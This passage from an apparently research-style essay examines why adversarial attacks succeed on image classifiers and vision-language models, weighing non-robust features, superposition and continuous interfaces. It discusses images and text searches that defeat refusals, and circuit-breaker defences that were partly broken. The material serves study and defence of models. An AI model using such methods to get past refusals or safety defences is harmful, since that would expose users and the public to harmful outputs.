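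Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to show that such features exist in real photographs. They trained a standard classifier, chose a wrong class for each training photograph, and made a small change that led the classifier to choose that class. They then relabelled the photograph with the wrong class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these relabelled pictures alone and tested it on untouched photographs with correct labels.

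They chose the wrong classes in two ways, at random and by a fixed rule that gave every dog, for example, the same wrong label. Under the fixed rule, a classifier that learned what the pictures visibly show would get the test photographs wrong. The table gives accuracy on the untouched photographs, including those from Restricted ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
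|---|---|---|
| Original, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered and relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered and relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new classifiers learned something about real cats from pictures that no person would call cats. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the altered pictures. The original attacks most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures, which suggests that attacks transfer because different networks pick up the same non-robust features.

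Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a human-centred phenomenon, because a classifier's training doesn't favour ears or a tail over any other predictive pattern. If they are right, this is some evidence that the model's concepts differ from ours, at least for image classifiers. They also say that their results don't rule out other causes.

### Disputes over the experiment

Part of the result may come from visible features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggests that the alterations contain faint traces of the target class's robust features. With random labels, a new classifier could learn from these traces because the rest of the visible content predicts nothing. Goh attributes at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to this leakage. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they designed the fixed rule to deal with this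 problem. Under that rule, visible features predict the wrong class, and a small change can't reverse them.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without altering any pictures. Wallace briefly trained a classifier to 63.1% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test and kept only the 18,768 training photographs that it had labelled wrongly. A new classifier trained only on these photographs and their wrong labels reached 49.7%. Wallace also had a network trained to read handwritten digits label photographs of clothing. A new network trained on those photographs and their meaningless labels read digits with 91% accuracy. Wallace concludes that wrong labels from a trained model contain information about that model, and that training on them is a form of distillation.

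Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new classifier learns the original model's features, which is their own hypothesis. If the original model calls a horse on grass a frog, it has probably linked green backgrounds with frogs, and the new one learns that link. Both sides can therefore accept that the new model inherits useful patterns. Wallace's result shows that a classifier can learn from wrong labels without any adversarial changes, so the success of the 2019 experiment is less specific to attacks than it first appears.

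Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that contain no useful features. The method lowers the loss for the wrong class on the attacked classifier while keeping ten other classifiers correct:

minimize L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here f is the attacked classifier, t the wrong class, y the right class and f₁ to f₁₀ the other classifiers. The attacks fooled f 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD attacks fooled a freshly trained classifier 52.1% of the time.

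Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. A classifier trained on ordinary PGD pictures got 23.7% of the real test labels right, while one trained on the non-transferring pictures got 2.5%. The second classifier had learned what the pictures visibly showed, and gave the shifted labels 75.9% of the time. Nakkiran concludes that some adversarial examples exploit features and others exploit bugs, meaning errors peculiar to one classifier. Engstrom and colleagues agree that both kinds exist and say they never claimed otherwise. They add that the non-transferring attacks fit their trend line, because training on pictures that fool no other model also doesn't help a new model label real pictures correctly.

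Images that defeat one vision-language model's refusals have mostly failed on other models, even though nobody designed them to fail there. This lack of transfer makes them look more like Nakkiran's bugs than like shared features. Attacks that ruin captions do transfer between models with the same encoder, so they may exploit patterns that the encoder learned from real photographs.

The account of Ilyas and colleagues explains wrong labels well, but extending it to refusals needs a further argument. A faint texture can help a classifier recognize cats because it occurs in photographs of cats, but it is hard to see what pattern in ordinary photographs would predict that a model should comply with a harmful request.

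Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features should count as features even for classifiers. They used classifiers trained on labels to extract two versions of CIFAR-10, one containing only robust features and one containing only non-robust features. They trained networks on each version in four ways: using labels, matching altered views of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. Then they fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with ordinary photographs. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

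Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. If they are right, these features are hardly concepts, because they help only with the task they came from. The result is less informative about vision-language models, whose encoders usually learn by matching pictures with captions, which was not one of the four training methods in the study.

### Good concepts in too little space

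A network could have exactly the right concepts and still be easy to attack because of superposition, which is representing more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so activating one partly activates or suppresses others.

Suppose a network has to classify a picture as a cat, a dog, a ship or a lorry, whichever has the most evidence, but can store only two numbers. It stores the evidence for a cat minus the evidence for a ship, and the evidence for a dog minus the evidence for a lorry. This works as long as most pictures show only one or two of the four. A picture with 0.6 for cat and 0.5 for dog is stored as 0.6 and 0.5, and the network outputs "cat". If an attacker adds 0.15 of evidence for a ship, the numbers become 0.45 and 0.5, and the network outputs "dog", even though the strongest evidence is still for a cat and ships are unrelated to dogs.

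Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks of this kind to more than 95% accuracy. Every input value counted as evidence for one class, so the researchers could recompute the right answer after any change. They also used the network's weights to work out the best attack. It changes each input in proportion to how much its class overlaps with the difference between the target class and the current one. PGD found almost the same pattern without the formula. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

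Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only cause. Their synthetic networks are a counterexample to the claim that humanlike concepts protect a system, because attacks worked even though every input meant exactly what the designers intended.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units, vulnerability rose with superposition, and adversarial training reduced both. Their evidence from ResNet18, an image classifier, is indirect because they could not control superposition there. Using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features, they found that PGD images activated an average of 351 features in the last stage, compared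 with 126 for clean images. They also reinterpret the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, proposing that the altered pictures carry overlapping combinations of useful features.

The two accounts may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made them drop exactly the 70 weak ones. This result is less striking because Elimadi defined robustness by amplitude, 6.0 for the strong features and 0.2 for the weak ones, so dropping a weak feature adds about 900 times less squared error than dropping a strong one. The study also covers only four levels of sparsity, which Elimadi chose because adversarially trained networks consistently dropped more features at those levels.

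Superposition doesn't explain why images are easier to attack than text, because language models have it too. Llama 3 8B, for example, represents more than 128,000 vocabulary entries with vectors of 4,096 numbers. Image attacks and text attacks both end up in the same crowded space.

### Control without a picture

The main objection to drawing conclusions about a model's concepts from how easily image attacks succeed is that attacks are just as easy where no visual concept is involved, most clearly in embedding attacks on text-only models.

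The attacker's goal also affects what an attack shows about the model's concepts. When a computed image makes LLaVA repeat one chosen sentence whatever the user asks, misreading the image doesn't explain the behaviour. A model that mistook a dog for a car would still give different answers to questions about the weather and the car's colour. An answer that ignores the question suggests that the attacker controls the output.

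A network can mislabel an image and still represent what the image shows. Fort found that when an attack made a classifier label a dog as a car, the network's intermediate layers still contained mostly dog-like features, and the error arose late in the computation.

This objection is strongest for attacks that target refusals or exact sentences, and weakest for attacks that replace what the model reports seeing. For example, small changes to an image reportedly make Qwen3-VL describe content that isn't in the picture, which looks much more like a changed view of the image.

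### Finding a weakness and having one

A defender of the concept explanation can reply that gradient descent only finds inputs to which the model already responds badly. On this view, the continuity of pixels explains why attackers found the image weaknesses first, but the weaknesses themselves come from something about the model.

Text attacks with better search found harmful inputs for Vicuna that the early methods had missed. A comparison of image and text attacks that used those early methods was therefore weak evidence of which channel had more weaknesses.

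However, the reply weakens the concept explanation. If harmful inputs exist in both channels, their existence can't show that the model's visual concepts are stranger than its verbal ones. At most, it shows that the model as a whole has flaws that people don't share. Even that conclusion needs more evidence than a count of harmful inputs, because a system with a vast number of possible inputs may fail on a tiny fraction of them for many reasons, including crowded storage and overfitting.

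Besides making shared weaknesses easier to find, a continuous interface can also allow inputs that a discrete one excludes. The altered embeddings that rounded back to the original request exploited a real weakness, but the text of the request itself did not.

### A defence that learned only from text

Circuit breakers trained only on text stopped nearly all the separately optimized images used to attack Chameleon. This suggests that the model handles harmful content similarly whether a picture or a text prompted it, since otherwise a defence trained on one should do little against the other.

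Rando and colleagues also recorded how often the model refused. The last column shows what remains after subtracting harmful answers and refusals. It is a minimum because the two judges could have flagged the same answer, which would then be subtracted twice.

| Attack on Chameleon-7B | Refusals before the defence | Refusals with the defence | Harmful answers with the defence | Neither, with the defence |
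|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.3% | 17.4% |
| Image, blended design | 13.8% | 66.2% | 0.0% | 33.8% |
| Image, embedding design | 16.3% | 64.6% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Text search | 22.5% | 37.5% | 10.0% | 52.5% |

About a third of the answers to image attacks, and half of those to text attacks, were neither harmful nor refusals. Rando and colleagues write that the defence often made the model unusable, with answers full of special characters, which they didn't count as successful attacks. Some of the protection therefore came from breaking the model's output, which would stop an attack regardless of the model's concepts.

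The attacks were not adapted to the defence either. Rando and colleagues computed them on the defended model, but with the same loss as before, which rewards an affirmative opening and ignores the internal states the defence acts on. A stronger attack had already broken circuit breakers on text-only models. Images optimized jointly on 20 requests still succeeded on 10% of new requests, which suggests that the protection has gaps.

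With these reservations, the result fits the view that image and text attacks lead to the same internal states, at least near the output. This is evidence of a shared concept of harmful content, or of a shared route to producing it. It is weak evidence about how the model understands pictures, because every harmful request in the test was text and the image was used only to get past the refusal. Models that gained vision after their text training might also share less between images and text than Chameleon does.

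### Observations that would separate the two explanations

The most useful test would compare attacks with equal amounts of input. On Chameleon, about 25 image tokens carry as many bits as 20 text tokens. An experimenter could run the same discrete search over both, changing the image tokens directly rather than the pixels. The interface explanation predicts similar success. If the image-token attack was still clearly more successful, the model's handling of pictures would be the likelier cause, provided that both sets of tokens were at the same place in the input.

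Random sampling could test whether image attacks are easier because images expose more weaknesses or because those weaknesses are easier to find. Researchers could repeat the brute-force test from GPT-2 on an aligned model, with random image tokens and random text tokens, and record how often each makes the model begin a compliant answer. Similar rates would mean that the two channels have about as many weaknesses and differ only in how easy they are to search. If compliance were too rare to observe, researchers could compare the average probability of a compliant opening instead.

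Researchers could also test whether the perturbations contain real visual information. For attacks that change a description, they could repeat the relabelling experiment with vision-language models. They would alter cat images so that one model describes them as ships, pair the images with the false descriptions, and train a new model only on these pairs. If the new model recognized ships in ordinary photographs, the perturbations would contain such information, as the concept explanation predicts. If it learned only to call cats ships, the perturbations would be closer to Nakkiran's bugs.

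Images that defeat refusals have no counterpart among ordinary photographs, but researchers could test whether the attack images depict something by showing several to people, or to an unrelated model, and asking which goal each one serves. Answers better than chance would suggest that they do, while answers no better than chance would fit an attack that exploits one model's numerical quirks.

The robust encoders resisted attacks best when the attacker could change each pixel only a little, so testing them without that limit could help separate the two explanations. If the model's concepts are the problem, an encoder with more humanlike concepts should keep resisting, or fail only on images that a person would also recognize as showing something relevant. If the interface is the problem, attacks should succeed again with images that look like noise, because the attacker can still adjust thousands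 of continuous values.
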